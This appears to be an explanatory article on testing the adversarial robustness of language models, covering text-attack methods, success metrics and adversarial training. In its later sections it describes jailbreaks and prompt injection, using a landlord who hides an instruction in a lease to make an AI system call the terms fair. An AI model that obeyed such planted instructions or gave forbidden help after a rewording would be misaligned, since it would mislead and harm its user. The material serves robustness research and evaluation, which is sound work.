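# Evaluating the robustness of generative language models to adversarial inputs without fixed labelled test sets

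## What a labelled test set does in a robustness test

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working properly on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers first measured it on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. They used a labelled test set, a collection of inputs for which people had already recorded the correct category, or label. They attacked each input and counted how many the model still classified correctly.

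Generative language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write free text. Most requests to them have no single correct output that could be recorded as a label. The older method of testing robustness relied on such labels, so testing these models requires other methods.

### Classifiers, generators and attackers

A text classifier computes a score for each label on its list and returns the label with the highest score. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the smallest change to a text x that produces a text x′ on which some wrong label scores at least as high as every other label. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Attackers may change characters,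 words or whole sentences. The definition assumes a list of labels, one of which is right, and a way to measure the size of a change.

A generative language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice is usually random, weighted by these probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.5 they have about 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature 0, by convention, the model always picks the most likely token. At any higher temperature, the same prompt can produce a different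 reply each time, so a single reply is only one sample of what the model might write.

The attacker's knowledge and resources matter as much as the model. A white-box attacker can see the model's internal parameters and compute which edits will change its scores, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. A threat model is a full statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted changes and resource limits. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact threat model for a testing platform developed at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. The attacker may send unlimited queries but knows nothing about the model's internals or the hidden instructions its operator has given it. The attacker aims to elicit unsafe text, extract private data, get around refusals or obtain insecure code. The providers' content filters stay on, so the attacker faces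 the deployed product rather than the bare model.

*AdversariaLLM (2025)*, which introduces a software toolbox for robustness research, lists inconsistently defined threat models among the common faults of existing test code, along with non-standard dataset splits and undisclosed criteria for judging success. Two results obtained under different threat models measure different things, even when both are percentages.

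### A worked example

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and gets 920 right. An attacker then makes small edits to the reviews, such as typos and synonym swaps. The classifier now misclassifies 300 of those 920 reviews and still gets the other 620 right.

Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still gets right under attack, here 620 out of 1,000, or 62%. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the attacker's goals that the attack achieves. For a classifier, the usual goal is to turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the 80 reviews that the classifier got wrong before the attack don't count. The ASR is therefore 300 out of 920, or about 33%. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) also uses only the correctly classified inputs as the denominator.

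Somebody who divides the same 300 flips by all 1,000 reviews gets 30%. The gap looks trivial here because the classifier was good to begin with. It grows when the classifier is poor:

| | Right before attack | Flipped | Robust accuracy | Flipped ÷ right before | Flipped ÷ all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 920 | 300 | 62% | 33% | 30% |
| Classifier B | 600 | 150 | 45% | 25% | 15% |

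Classifier B has the lower attack success rate with either denominator, but it is still less reliable under attack because it gave fewer correct answers to begin with.

*Decomposed Trust (2025)*, a study of compressed language models, uses a third measure: the drop in accuracy from clean to attacked inputs, averaged over every input. For classifier A, that drop is 30 points if the 80 initial errors remain errors. If the attacker edits those inputs too and 20 of them become correct, the drop shrinks to 28 points, even though the attack does the same damage to the other 920. All of these measures are valid, but a figure of "30%" is almost useless unless its denominator is stated.

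### What the labels supplied

The obvious contribution of the labels is the right answer for each review. Scoring then needs no judgement: a program compares two words.

Labels also give testers a basis for saying that an edit should not have changed the classifier's answer. An edit may really turn a positive review into a negative one, but testers usually assume that a small edit leaves the correct label unchanged, so they count any change in the output as an error. This assumption has proved unreliable, and testers can check it only because they have labels.

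Wang and colleagues tested at scale whether labels still hold after automatic attacks. They ran the attacks on GLUE, a standard collection of labelled language tasks, and used an automatic filter to remove texts with too many altered words and texts that fooled one model but not others. They showed each remaining text to five annotators and kept it only if at least four agreed and the majority label matched the original. Around 90% of the attack outputs were excluded, but the automatic filter alone removed 60–80%, some of them for failing to fool a second model, which has no bearing on whether the label still holds. The annotators' results are more informative. They disagreed too much about 30–40% of the texts they saw and settled on a different label for a further 20–30%.

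Other checks gave similar results. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text? (2023)*, 378 adults gave the recorded label to about 72% of attacked texts and 89% of the originals, so they disagreed with the dataset about one time in nine even without an attack. A small human check in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers (2024)* found that only 59% of one attack's outputs and 50% of another's had kept their original label. The same paper notes that such rates vary widely across the literature, mainly because there is no agreed way to measure them.

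This correction is substantial for the film reviews. Suppose a human would now also read 100 of the 300 flipped reviews as negative. The classifier was right about those 100, so the attack success rate falls to 200 out of 920, about 22%, and robust accuracy rises to 72%.

Finally, a labelled test set provides a fixed population to average over. Every classifier is tested on the same 1,000 reviews, so 62% for one and 45% for another are comparable. If the reviews are a random sample from a larger body, the 62% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. The limit on edits also ties the attacker to this population, because each attack starts from one of the reviews and has to stay close to it. However, developers can tune a model to a fixed set, so Wang and colleagues published a small part of their collection, kept the 4,978-item test set hidden, and scored models that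 other researchers submitted.

### One open request

Now put this to a chatbot: "I signed a one-year lease and need to move out after seven months. What are my options?"

There is no right answer to compare a reply with. A good reply depends on the country and the contract, and might begin with subletting, a break clause, or talking to the landlord. Two equally good replies may have hardly a sentence in common, and the same model will write both at ordinary sampling temperatures.

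With the film reviews, any difference in output after a harmless edit was a failure, but a difference in the advice given to the tenant is not by itself evidence of an error. If the tenant's question gains a sentence saying that they have already given notice in writing, good advice should change. If it gains a few typos, the advice should stay the same in substance, but its wording will shift anyway, as it would if the tenant asked the same question twice.

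Nobody has a list of the whole population of questions tenants ask. A researcher could usefully collect 1,000 of them, but an attacker need not start from one of the 1,000 or stay near it. In *Position*, a paper that is pessimistic about the whole field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that work on classifiers had clear goals, bounded edits and accuracy on a test set. Language models have no single task to secure, researchers almost always let the attacker type anything, and training data covers so much of the internet that a truly held-out test set "no longer really exists".

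### Three ways to fail

A generative model can fail under attack in at least three ways, and they lose different parts of what the labels used to provide.

The model can give a worse answer to the task. For example, it may give the tenant wrong advice when the question contains misspellings or an irrelevant paragraph. This failure is the most similar to the misclassified review, and all the losses just described apply to it.

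A model can comply with a request that it should refuse. Suppose the tenant asks for help forging the landlord's signature, and some rewording of the request gets the help. An input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse is a jailbreak. This case is easier than the film reviews in one respect, because forgery instructions are unacceptable however the user phrases the request, so nobody has to show that an edit preserved the original meaning. But as Rando and colleagues point out, the old limit on edits existed because the right answer depended on the input, so swapping a picture of a cat for one of a dog is not an interesting attack. When an output is forbidden for every input, there is no natural limit on the attacker. Somebody also still has to decide whether a reply contains usable help, and both people and automated judges sometimes get this wrong.

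Finally, the model can follow instructions from someone other than its user. Suppose the tenant uploads the lease for a summary, and the landlord has hidden an instruction in it for any AI system to describe the terms as fair. This is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the model reads divert it from its user's task. The summary may contain nothing that looks harmful, so a test that checks only for dangerous text would miss the attack. Rando and colleagues treat prompt injection as a separate research area from jailbreaks.

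### Making a generative model answer with a label

One way round the difficulty is to use the generative model as a classifier. The first version of the Qatar platform, described in *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), does this with 576 prompts from Adversarial GLUE, covering five tasks that include judging the sentiment of a sentence, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt includes an instruction to answer with an exact word, such as "positive" or "negative". A program extracts the label from each reply, and the score is the share of replies whose label matches the recorded one. A companion test does the same with about 38,000 prompts that other researchers produced by attacking three open chat models.

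This brings back everything the labels supplied, and it is easy to run and repeat. GPT-4o got 90% of the attacked prompts right on one sentence-inference task and 50% on a harder one with three possible answers. But the published scores cover only attacked prompts, with no matching accuracy on the unedited originals, so they don't show how far the attack, rather than the task's difficulty, explains the 50% score.

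Some of the scores look like failures to answer in the right format. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-14B (one trained on another model's outputs) scored 0.00% on attacked sentiment prompts, where guessing would get about half. Adversarial prompts can push a model below chance, but misreading alone is unlikely to produce a score of exactly zero. The same model scored about 31% on sentences that the testers had only restyled, such as by turning them into tweets or Biblical prose, again with two possible answers. Most likely, it often failed to produce a label in the expected form, and the program marked those replies wrong. The 2026 paper describes the low scores of such models as a collapse of robustness and gives some evidence for this: on 50 attacked sentiment prompts, the internal states of two distilled models bore almost no resemblance to those of the originals. This shows that distillation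 changed the models a great deal, but not that they misjudged the sentiment.

The prompts, which date from 2021, are also outdated. The automatically generated ones came from attacks on BERT and RoBERTa, two much older classifiers, so nobody searched for weak points in the models now under test. Because the test set is hidden, an outside platform has to use the published items, which any recent model may have been trained on. Deniz and colleagues themselves warned in 2025 that public benchmarks inflate scores, and proposed private ones.

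The larger gap is that the labelled test doesn't cover jailbreak resistance. The 2025 paper's list of tests describes the 576 items as "jailbreak prompts", but they ask the model to sort sentences as positive or negative, which it has no reason to refuse. The 2026 version tests jailbreaks separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o scored almost the same on its adversarial label tests (61.6 and 62.6), but 98.5 and 51.4 on jailbreak resistance. The label scores therefore gave no indication of which model was easier to talk into a forbidden answer.

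Neither version's list of tests includes prompt injection. The label score doesn't measure the quality of a long free-text reply under attack, because the model never writes one. The 2026 platform runs most prompts only once, at temperature 0. That may be enough for a one-word label, but the tenant's chatbot samples a new reply each time, and this setup tests only the most likely one.

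## How surveys sort attacks: characters, words, sentences and mixtures

Most attacks on text classifiers change part of an existing text, and surveys usually sort them by the size of that part. Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, and Goyal and colleagues use four levels: characters, words, sentences and "multi-level" mixtures. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models*, also record the level, but sort first by how much the attacker knows about the model. They note that the level of an attack matches the unit the target model reads, since some classifiers read single characters and others read whole words.

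Take a one-sentence film review that people would label positive: "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful." An attacker who wants a classifier to label it negative could try any of these:

| Level | Attacked review | Still positive to a reader? |
|---|---|---|
| Character | The plot is thin but the acting is wodnerful. | Yes |
| Word | The plot is thin but the acting is marvellous. | Yes |
| Word | The plot is thin but the acting is unbelievable. | Unclear |
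| Sentence (added) | The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful. The film my brother saw was dreadful. | Yes |
| Sentence (rewritten) | The acting is wonderful but the plot is thin. | Less clearly |
| Mixture | The plot is thin but the acting is marvelolus. The film my brother saw was dreadful. | Yes |

### Characters

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, an attack that needs the classifier's scores but not its parameters. It first finds the words that matter most to the prediction. One way is to replace each word in turn with a placeholder meaning "unknown" and measure how far the score for the predicted label falls. Suppose the classifier gives a review a 90% score for "positive". If replacing "wonderful" lowers the score to 35% and replacing "acting" lowers it only to 88%,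 DeepWordBug ranks "wonderful" as more important.

Gao and colleagues also designed word scores for classifiers that read from left to right. A word's head score is the classifier's score for the text up to and including that word, minus its score for the text that stops just before it. The tail score is the classifier's score for the text from that word onward, minus its score for the text that starts just after it. A weighted sum of the two accounts for the context on both sides.

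DeepWordBug then misspells the top few words by swapping, substituting, deleting or inserting letters. A person can easily read "wodnerful", but many classifiers of the time looked up each word in a fixed dictionary and treated anything missing as "unknown". One typo could therefore erase the most important word in the review. The attack cut accuracy by an average of 68% on a word-based classifier and 48% on one that read characters. Current language models split an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces instead of discarding it, so this weakness has mostly gone, though typos can still affect their output.

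*TextBugger* (2018) describes a similar attack that also worked on commercial services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. Without access to the model's parameters, the attack finds the most important sentence, then the most important words in it. It tries five edits on each word and keeps the most damaging one. Four of the edits insert, delete, swap or disguise characters (for example, replacing the letter o with a zero), and the fifth substitutes a word with a similar meaning.

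The usual weakness of character attacks is that a spell-checker can catch them. An attacker can add more typos, but Vijayaraghavan (2019) warns in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* that too much misspelling may irreversibly change the text's meaning.

### Words

Replacing whole words gets past the spell-checker. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which works as follows:

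1. Delete each word in turn and measure the effect. If the predicted label stays the same, the word's importance is the fall in that label's score. If the label flips, add the rise in the new label's score. Deleting "wonderful" takes "positive" from 90% to 35% and "negative" from 10% to 65%, so its importance is 55 + 55 = 110 points.
2. Ignore function words such as "the", and start with the most important word that remains.
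3. Find up to 50 near-synonyms in a word embedding, which represents words as lists of numbers so that similar words lie close together. Keep only those with the same part of speech.
4. Try each candidate in the sentence. Reject it if a separate model gives the old and new sentences too low a similarity score.
5. If any candidate flips the label, choose the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that most reduces the score for the correct label, and go on to the next word.

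In the review, "tremendous" might bring the positive score down to 60%, lower than any other synonym would. TextFooler would keep it and move on to "acting". If replacing that with "performance" lowers the score to 45%, the classifier labels "The plot is thin but the performance is tremendous" as negative.

On single-sentence film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a leading model at the time, from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about a sixth of the words. When Jin and colleagues picked the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so most of the drop comes from the ranking step.

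The synonyms are the weakness here, because many words have several senses. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a man "shows" ransom money to another man, and "shows" was replaced with "testify". *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes a review in which TextFooler changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one and a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, which was arguably correct for the altered review.

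### Sentences

Sentence-level attacks add new sentences or rewrite existing ones. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced AddSent, the best-known early example. AddSent targets systems that answer a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph.

AddSent first changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution becomes one about NBC and foreign distribution. AddSent then picks a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one. About 50 hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, such as "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five crowdworkers independently correct the grammar, and three more remove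 any sentence that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the real answer. AddSent appends each surviving sentence to the paragraph in turn and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

Under AddSent, the average F1 score across sixteen systems, which measures word overlap with the recorded answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. People's scores fell less, from 92.6% to 79.5%, and because AddSent takes the worst of up to five attempts, that drop also counts ordinary human mistakes. When Jia and Liang added one approved sentence at random, people scored 89.2%.

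TextFooler tests whether classifiers react to changes they should ignore, a mistake Jia and Liang call oversensitivity. AddSent tests for the opposite mistake, which they call overstability, where a system misses a difference it should notice. Zhang and colleagues describe a study of dialogue systems that similarly separates paraphrases and grammar mistakes, which should not change the reply, from negations and antonyms, which should. For free text, this distinction is more useful than the four levels because it specifies whether the output should change.

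AddSent's weakness is that its examples follow a fixed pattern. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) explains that a model trained on them can learn to ignore the last sentence or to avoid the small set of fake answers. The paper's own version varies the position of the added sentence and the fake answers.

One rewriting method, SCPN, takes a sentence and a target grammatical structure and generates a paraphrase with that structure. But Jia and Liang avoided paraphrasing because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Even swapping the two halves of the film review, without changing any words, makes it sound less favourable.

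### Mixtures, and where the levels overlap

The standard example of a mixed attack is HotFlip, which requires access to the model's parameters. It uses the model's gradients (the rates at which its error changes with small changes in the input) to estimate the effect of every possible character swap at once, then searches for a combination of swaps that work together. An extension of HotFlip swaps whole words, with limits on similarity and part of speech. Vijayaraghavan's attack combines paraphrasing with character edits. Goyal and colleagues describe mixed attacks as more successful but more complicated and computationally intensive.

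The surveys often disagree about how to classify an attack. Zhang and colleagues list HotFlip as a character attack, while Huq and Pervin call it multi-level. Goyal and colleagues discuss TextBugger under both headings. AddSent is a word-level attack in Zhang and colleagues' table and a sentence-level attack in the other two surveys. Huq and Pervin's sentence-level section even includes a method that replaces a single word. These inconsistencies are minor, but they make it risky to compare "word-level robustness" across papers without checking which attacks each paper used.

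### The premise behind the smallest change

Goyal and colleagues' definition of an attack, the smallest change that gives a wrong label the top score, covers all four levels. If fᵢ is the classifier's score for label i, an attacker who turns a text x into x′ has to

minimise ‖x′ − x‖, subject to max over i ≠ target of fᵢ(x′) − f_target(x′) ≤ 0.

The version in Zhang and colleagues' survey instead sets a maximum size of change and looks for the greatest error within it.

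Both versions come from work on images, where subtracting one picture from another makes sense. For text, Gao and colleagues suggest edit distance, the number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other. Edit distance tracks meaning badly. Misspelling "wonderful" as "wodnerful" takes two edits and replacing it with the synonym "marvellous" takes eight, but inserting "not" before it, which reverses the review, takes only four, including the space.

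The more serious problem is that neither formula has a term for the correct label of x′. Both rely on the shaky assumption that a small edit doesn't change the label. Jia and Liang's more careful definition requires the attack to produce a new text together with an answer that people agree is correct for it.

### What people made of the attacked texts

Jin and colleagues asked human raters to label 100 film-review sentences before and after TextFooler altered them, and the labels matched 92% of the time. They matched 85% of the time on 100 sentence pairs, where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The raters also judged most of the altered sentences similar to the originals.

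Morris and colleagues asked people whether the edits preserved the meaning, rather than whether the two sentences were similar, because sentences that differ by a few words can look similar and mean different things. People answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, another synonym attack, averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found extra errors in half of TextFooler's texts.

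These results are compatible with Jin and colleagues' figures, since an edit can spoil the meaning without changing the label. A "sappy motorbike" is nonsense in a film review, but a reader may still tell whether the critic liked the film. An edit can also change the label while keeping most of the meaning. Jin and colleagues point out that "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a running kid, but "a girl is running" does not. Each task therefore needs its own check on the label.

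Wang and colleagues ran such a check on a larger scale, and their stage-by-stage figures show how much the attacks differ. The table gives the share of texts passing the automatic filter that the annotators then rejected. CompAttack is Wang and colleagues' own mixture of typos and word substitutions. The last column is a rough estimate for unedited texts, calculated from the annotators' individual accuracy assuming independent mistakes.

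| Task | TextBugger | TextFooler | CompAttack | Unedited (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentiment | 22% | 63% | 50% | 9% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 35% | 78% | 83% | 25% |
| The same question, smaller dataset (RTE) | 26% | 57% | 59% | 15% |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | 54% | 75% | 71% | 15% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 45% | 71% | 74% | 14% |

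Typos preserve the label best on every task. On MNLI, the rejection rate for TextBugger is only about ten points above the estimate for unedited text, so ordinary human disagreement may account for much of it. Synonym substitution does far worse, and mixing it with typos does not help much. This complicates sorting attacks by level, because the attack that best preserves the label also looks the most obviously altered.

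The 63% for film sentiment is also well below Jin and colleagues' 92% agreement. Part of the gap comes from requiring four out of five annotators to agree. Another part probably comes from the automatic filter, which kept only texts that misled two further models. Competent classifiers will tend to label a review "negative" if it has really become negative, so Wang and colleagues' filter favours texts whose correct label has changed.

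Morris and colleagues then tested how much of TextFooler's success depended on bad edits. They kept its search method but required closer synonyms and more similar sentences, and added a grammar checker. The average meaning score rose to about 4. The success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on film review sentences and from 93.2% to 5.3% on restaurant and business reviews. It fell by at least 71 percentage points on each of five datasets.

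The classifiers were not necessarily robust all along. Strict similarity limits also reject good synonyms, so 10.6% is better read as a minimum for this kind of attack. Morris and colleagues say that careful paraphrasing might do better. But most of the successes in the original figure depended on edits that the stricter rules would not allow.

### Sorting attacks by their parts

Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, argue that sorting by level exaggerates the differences between attacks, since a trivial modification can move an attack from one category to another. They divide each attack into four parts instead: a goal, a set of permitted changes, a search method and a set of constraints. Laid out this way, DeepWordBug and TextFooler look much alike:

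| | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Permitted changes | Misspellings | Near-synonyms |
| Search | Rank words, then edit the top few | Rank words, then replace them one at a time |
| Constraints | Few characters changed | Same part of speech, similar word and sentence |

This shows which part is responsible for a result. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, which suggested that TextFooler's search was better. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same constraints, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% with TextFooler's original constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones, but it needed at least 40 times as many queries. Changing the constraints shifted the success rate by about 80 percentage points, compared with a few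 points for changing the search. Roth and colleagues conclude that attacks with different constraints cannot be ranked by success rate.

Their scheme also suits models that write text better, because the attacker's goal need not be a wrong label. In one of their examples, an attacker changes "100F" to "102F" in an English sentence, and the German translation contains "22C". The edit changes the meaning, so a correct translation should change too. But "22C" is wrong for either temperature, so a tester can identify the error without assuming that the output should have stayed the same.

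Roth and colleagues restrict the scheme to attacks that modify individual tokens, and say that it does not extend easily to methods that train a model to write the attack.

### When the size of the edit stops mattering

In Goyal and colleagues' formula, a smaller edit makes a better attack, but this doesn't hold for jailbreaks. A tenant who wants help forging a landlord's signature might get it by changing two words of a refused request or by writing three new pages. If both prompts produce the same usable instructions, the model has failed equally badly in both cases. The tenant could also have written the longer prompt first, and then there would be no original to compare it with.

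The prompt doesn't have to look natural either. Morris and colleagues had already noted a similar case in the distribution of illegal PDFs, where readers know that somebody has altered the document and don't care as long as the content survives. A user attempting a jailbreak similarly has no human reader to deceive.

The size of an attack's change to the input may be a poor guide to the attack's strength. In an early experiment, Jia and Liang compared two attacks that add a short string of words to the end of a paragraph. AddSent adds a grammatical sentence, while AddAny adds ten words of gibberish. On the four systems where they tried both, AddSent reduced the average F1 score from 75.7% to 31.3%, and AddAny reduced it to 6.7%. AddAny did not have to produce grammatical text, had access to the probabilities the system gave to different answers, and sometimes sent thousands of queries per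 question. These advantages explain the difference in scores much better than the length of the added text does.

The attacker's aim has to stay fixed in a jailbreak test. If the tenant rewrites the request as a question about the history of handwriting and the chatbot replies with only history, the attack has failed, even though the chatbot didn't refuse. Testers therefore have to check whether the output provides what the attacker originally wanted.

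Prompt injection exposes a different gap. A landlord who hides an instruction in a lease has added a sentence to a document, so the surveys' scheme would file the attack next to AddSent. But AddSent plants a misleading fact for the system to confuse with the answer, while the landlord plants a command. The landlord also isn't the user. A scheme for generative models needs to record who supplies the text, where it enters and what it is meant to achieve:

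| Failure | Who supplies the text | Where it enters | Aim | Limit on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answer | The user, perhaps by accident | The question | Wrong or poorer advice | The question must keep its meaning |
| Jailbreak | The user | The prompt | Forbidden help | None, if the reply serves the aim |
| Prompt injection | A third party | A document the model reads | Diverting the model from the user's task | The user may need to overlook it |

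The description should also include the attacker's access and budget. Deniz and colleagues' 2026 threat model specifies knowledge, queries and goals, and does not use the four levels. The levels are still a good checklist for the first row of the table, where a tester wants to know whether typos, synonyms or irrelevant sentences worsen the advice the tenant gets. For the other two rows, the levels describe how an attacker wrote the text, which has little bearing on how much harm it can do.

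## Adversarial training, with and without labels

Developers can also use attacks to make a model more robust. In adversarial training, they attack the model while it is learning and train it to respond correctly to the attacked inputs. Much of the published work on defending language-processing models takes this approach, according to Goyal and colleagues. Adversarial training began with classifiers, where the label determines the correct response. For generative models, developers have had to find a substitute for the label.

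### The two-level problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make a classifier's average error small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the error small even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, give the standard formula, which comes from work on images:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

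- x is an input, y is its label, and E is the average over the training data.
- δ is the attacker's change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the largest size allowed.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, and f_θ(x + δ) is the model's output on the changed input.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label.

The attacker solves the inner problem (max), and the developer solves the outer problem (min). Suppose a classifier gives a favourable film review a 90% probability of being positive. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, which here is 0.11. If the worst allowed change to the review lowers the probability to 40%, the loss rises to 0.92. In adversarial training, the developer tries to reduce this higher loss.

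Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so every practical method approximates it. Goyal and colleagues sort these methods into five families, which differ mainly in how they find δ and where they get y.

### Adding attacked texts to the training data

The most direct method is data augmentation. A developer runs an attack such as TextFooler on the training texts, gives each altered text the label of the original, and adds it to the training set.

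This extends the labelling problem from testing to training. If an attack has changed a text's correct label, training on that text with its old label teaches the classifier a wrong answer. Some methods in the survey choose edits that are less likely to change the correct label. One changes the product category in a customer review, say from kettles to headphones, because the category shouldn't affect whether the customer was pleased.

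The attacked texts also go out of date. If the developer creates them only once, before retraining, they exploit the old model's weak points, and the retrained model may have different ones.

### Perturbing the embeddings

A developer can't change a word slightly the way they can darken a pixel slightly. Methods in the second family therefore leave the text alone and perturb the numbers in its word embeddings, using gradients to find the small change that would raise the loss fastest. Goyal and colleagues call this family regularisation, a general term for techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely.

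The standard procedure takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the model on the final perturbation. Each step requires a full pass forward and backward through the network, so ten steps make training roughly ten times as expensive. Zhu and colleagues' method, FreeLB, gets more out of the same passes:

1. Take a batch of labelled sentences, convert the words to embeddings X, and add a small random perturbation δ.
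2. Compute the loss on X + δ. A single backward pass gives the gradient for the parameters as well as the gradient for δ.
3. Divide the parameter gradient by K, the planned number of steps, and add it to a running total.
4. Move δ a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss. If δ is now larger than ε, shrink it back to the limit.
5. After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the parameters once, using the running total.

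FreeLB keeps the parameter gradients from the intermediate steps, which the standard procedure discards, so the model in effect trains on K differently perturbed copies of each sentence.

FreeLB raised the overall GLUE score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, from 88.5 to 88.8. Both models were scored on ordinary text, not adversarial inputs, and Zhu and colleagues were explicitly studying generalisation (performance on new inputs) rather than security. The gains are small, but in image recognition adversarial training had tended to reduce accuracy on clean inputs, by as much as 15% on one standard dataset.

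Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, said they did not intend their version of adversarial training as a defence against attackers, because a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer.

Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker who can alter embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can only alter text. The first attacker can move embeddings in more directions, but not necessarily as far. Swapping a word for its synonym may move the embedding much further than the ε allowed in training, in which case the training never covered that swap. Goyal and colleagues describe FreeLB++, a successor to FreeLB that searches a larger region because FreeLB's was too narrow.

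### Training a second network to attack

In generator-discriminator methods, a second network learns to produce the attacks. One system in the survey is built for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its generator produces new sentences using outside knowledge and hand-written rules, while the classifier learns to classify them. The two train together, so the attacks adapt as the classifier changes, unlike a fixed set of attacked texts.

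The generator has to pick whole words, so gradients can't flow smoothly back to it from the classifier. Another system therefore uses reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the generator's reward. That generator swaps words for synonyms, related words or more general terms, so the labelling problem remains.

### Virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training does away with the label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced the method, and a fuller account appeared in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017). For each input x, the loss is

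LDS(x, θ) = D[ p(y | x, θ̂), p(y | x + r, θ) ]

where r is the perturbation, no larger than ε, that makes the two outputs differ most. The term p(y | x, θ) stands for the probabilities that a model with parameters θ gives to the possible labels of x. The hat on θ̂ marks the current parameters, which the calculation treats as fixed. D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they match. The name LDS is short for local distributional smoothness.

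There is a y in this formula, but it runs over all the possible labels and is not a recorded answer. Ordinary adversarial training compares the output on the perturbed input with the true label. Here the comparison is with the model's own output on the clean input, which serves as a "virtual" label. (Goyal and colleagues' survey attaches that term to the input instead, which makes its version of the formula hard to follow.)

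For example, the model might give an unlabelled film review a 70% probability of being positive and 30% of being negative, but give the perturbed copy 45% and 55%. With the usual choice of D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the loss is about 0.13. It would be zero if the copy also got 70% and 30%.

This calculation does not use the review's true label. If the review is actually negative, training still pulls the copy towards the wrong answer. A model that answered 50–50 to every review would have a virtual adversarial loss of zero. The full training objective therefore adds the average of this loss, over labelled and unlabelled inputs, to the ordinary loss on the labelled ones. The model learns the task from the labels, and the extra term extends what it has learned to nearby inputs.

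To find r, the method starts from a tiny random change and computes the gradient of D there. It can't start from r = 0 because the two outputs are then identical and D is at its minimum, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction to move in. Training takes at most about three times as much computation as usual.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow applied this method to the embeddings of film reviews, using 25,000 labelled reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones. The error rate on clean test reviews fell from 7.39% to 5.91%. They also replaced the worst-case perturbation with random noise of a similar size, but every adversarial method beat every random one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a step in a random direction hardly changes the loss, so noise rarely exposes a weak point.

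The same loss could in principle apply to a generative model's next-token probabilities. Comparing probabilities would avoid the problem that two equally good replies to the tenant can be worded differently. But consistency alone doesn't protect against jailbreaks, because a chatbot that is equally likely to explain forgery before and after the perturbation has a loss of zero.

### People in the loop

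The last family relies on people to write or check the attacks. Its best-known product is Adversarial NLI, a dataset for natural language inference. As Goyal and colleagues describe, annotators read a short passage, mostly from Wikipedia, and wrote a statement meant to fool a leading model. The researchers tried each statement on the model, and other people verified the answers. Three rounds produced about 103,000 examples, which developers can use for training as well as testing.

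Another project in the survey did much the same for offensive language. Crowd workers looked for offensive messages that a classifier had marked as safe, the developers retrained the classifier, and the workers tried again.

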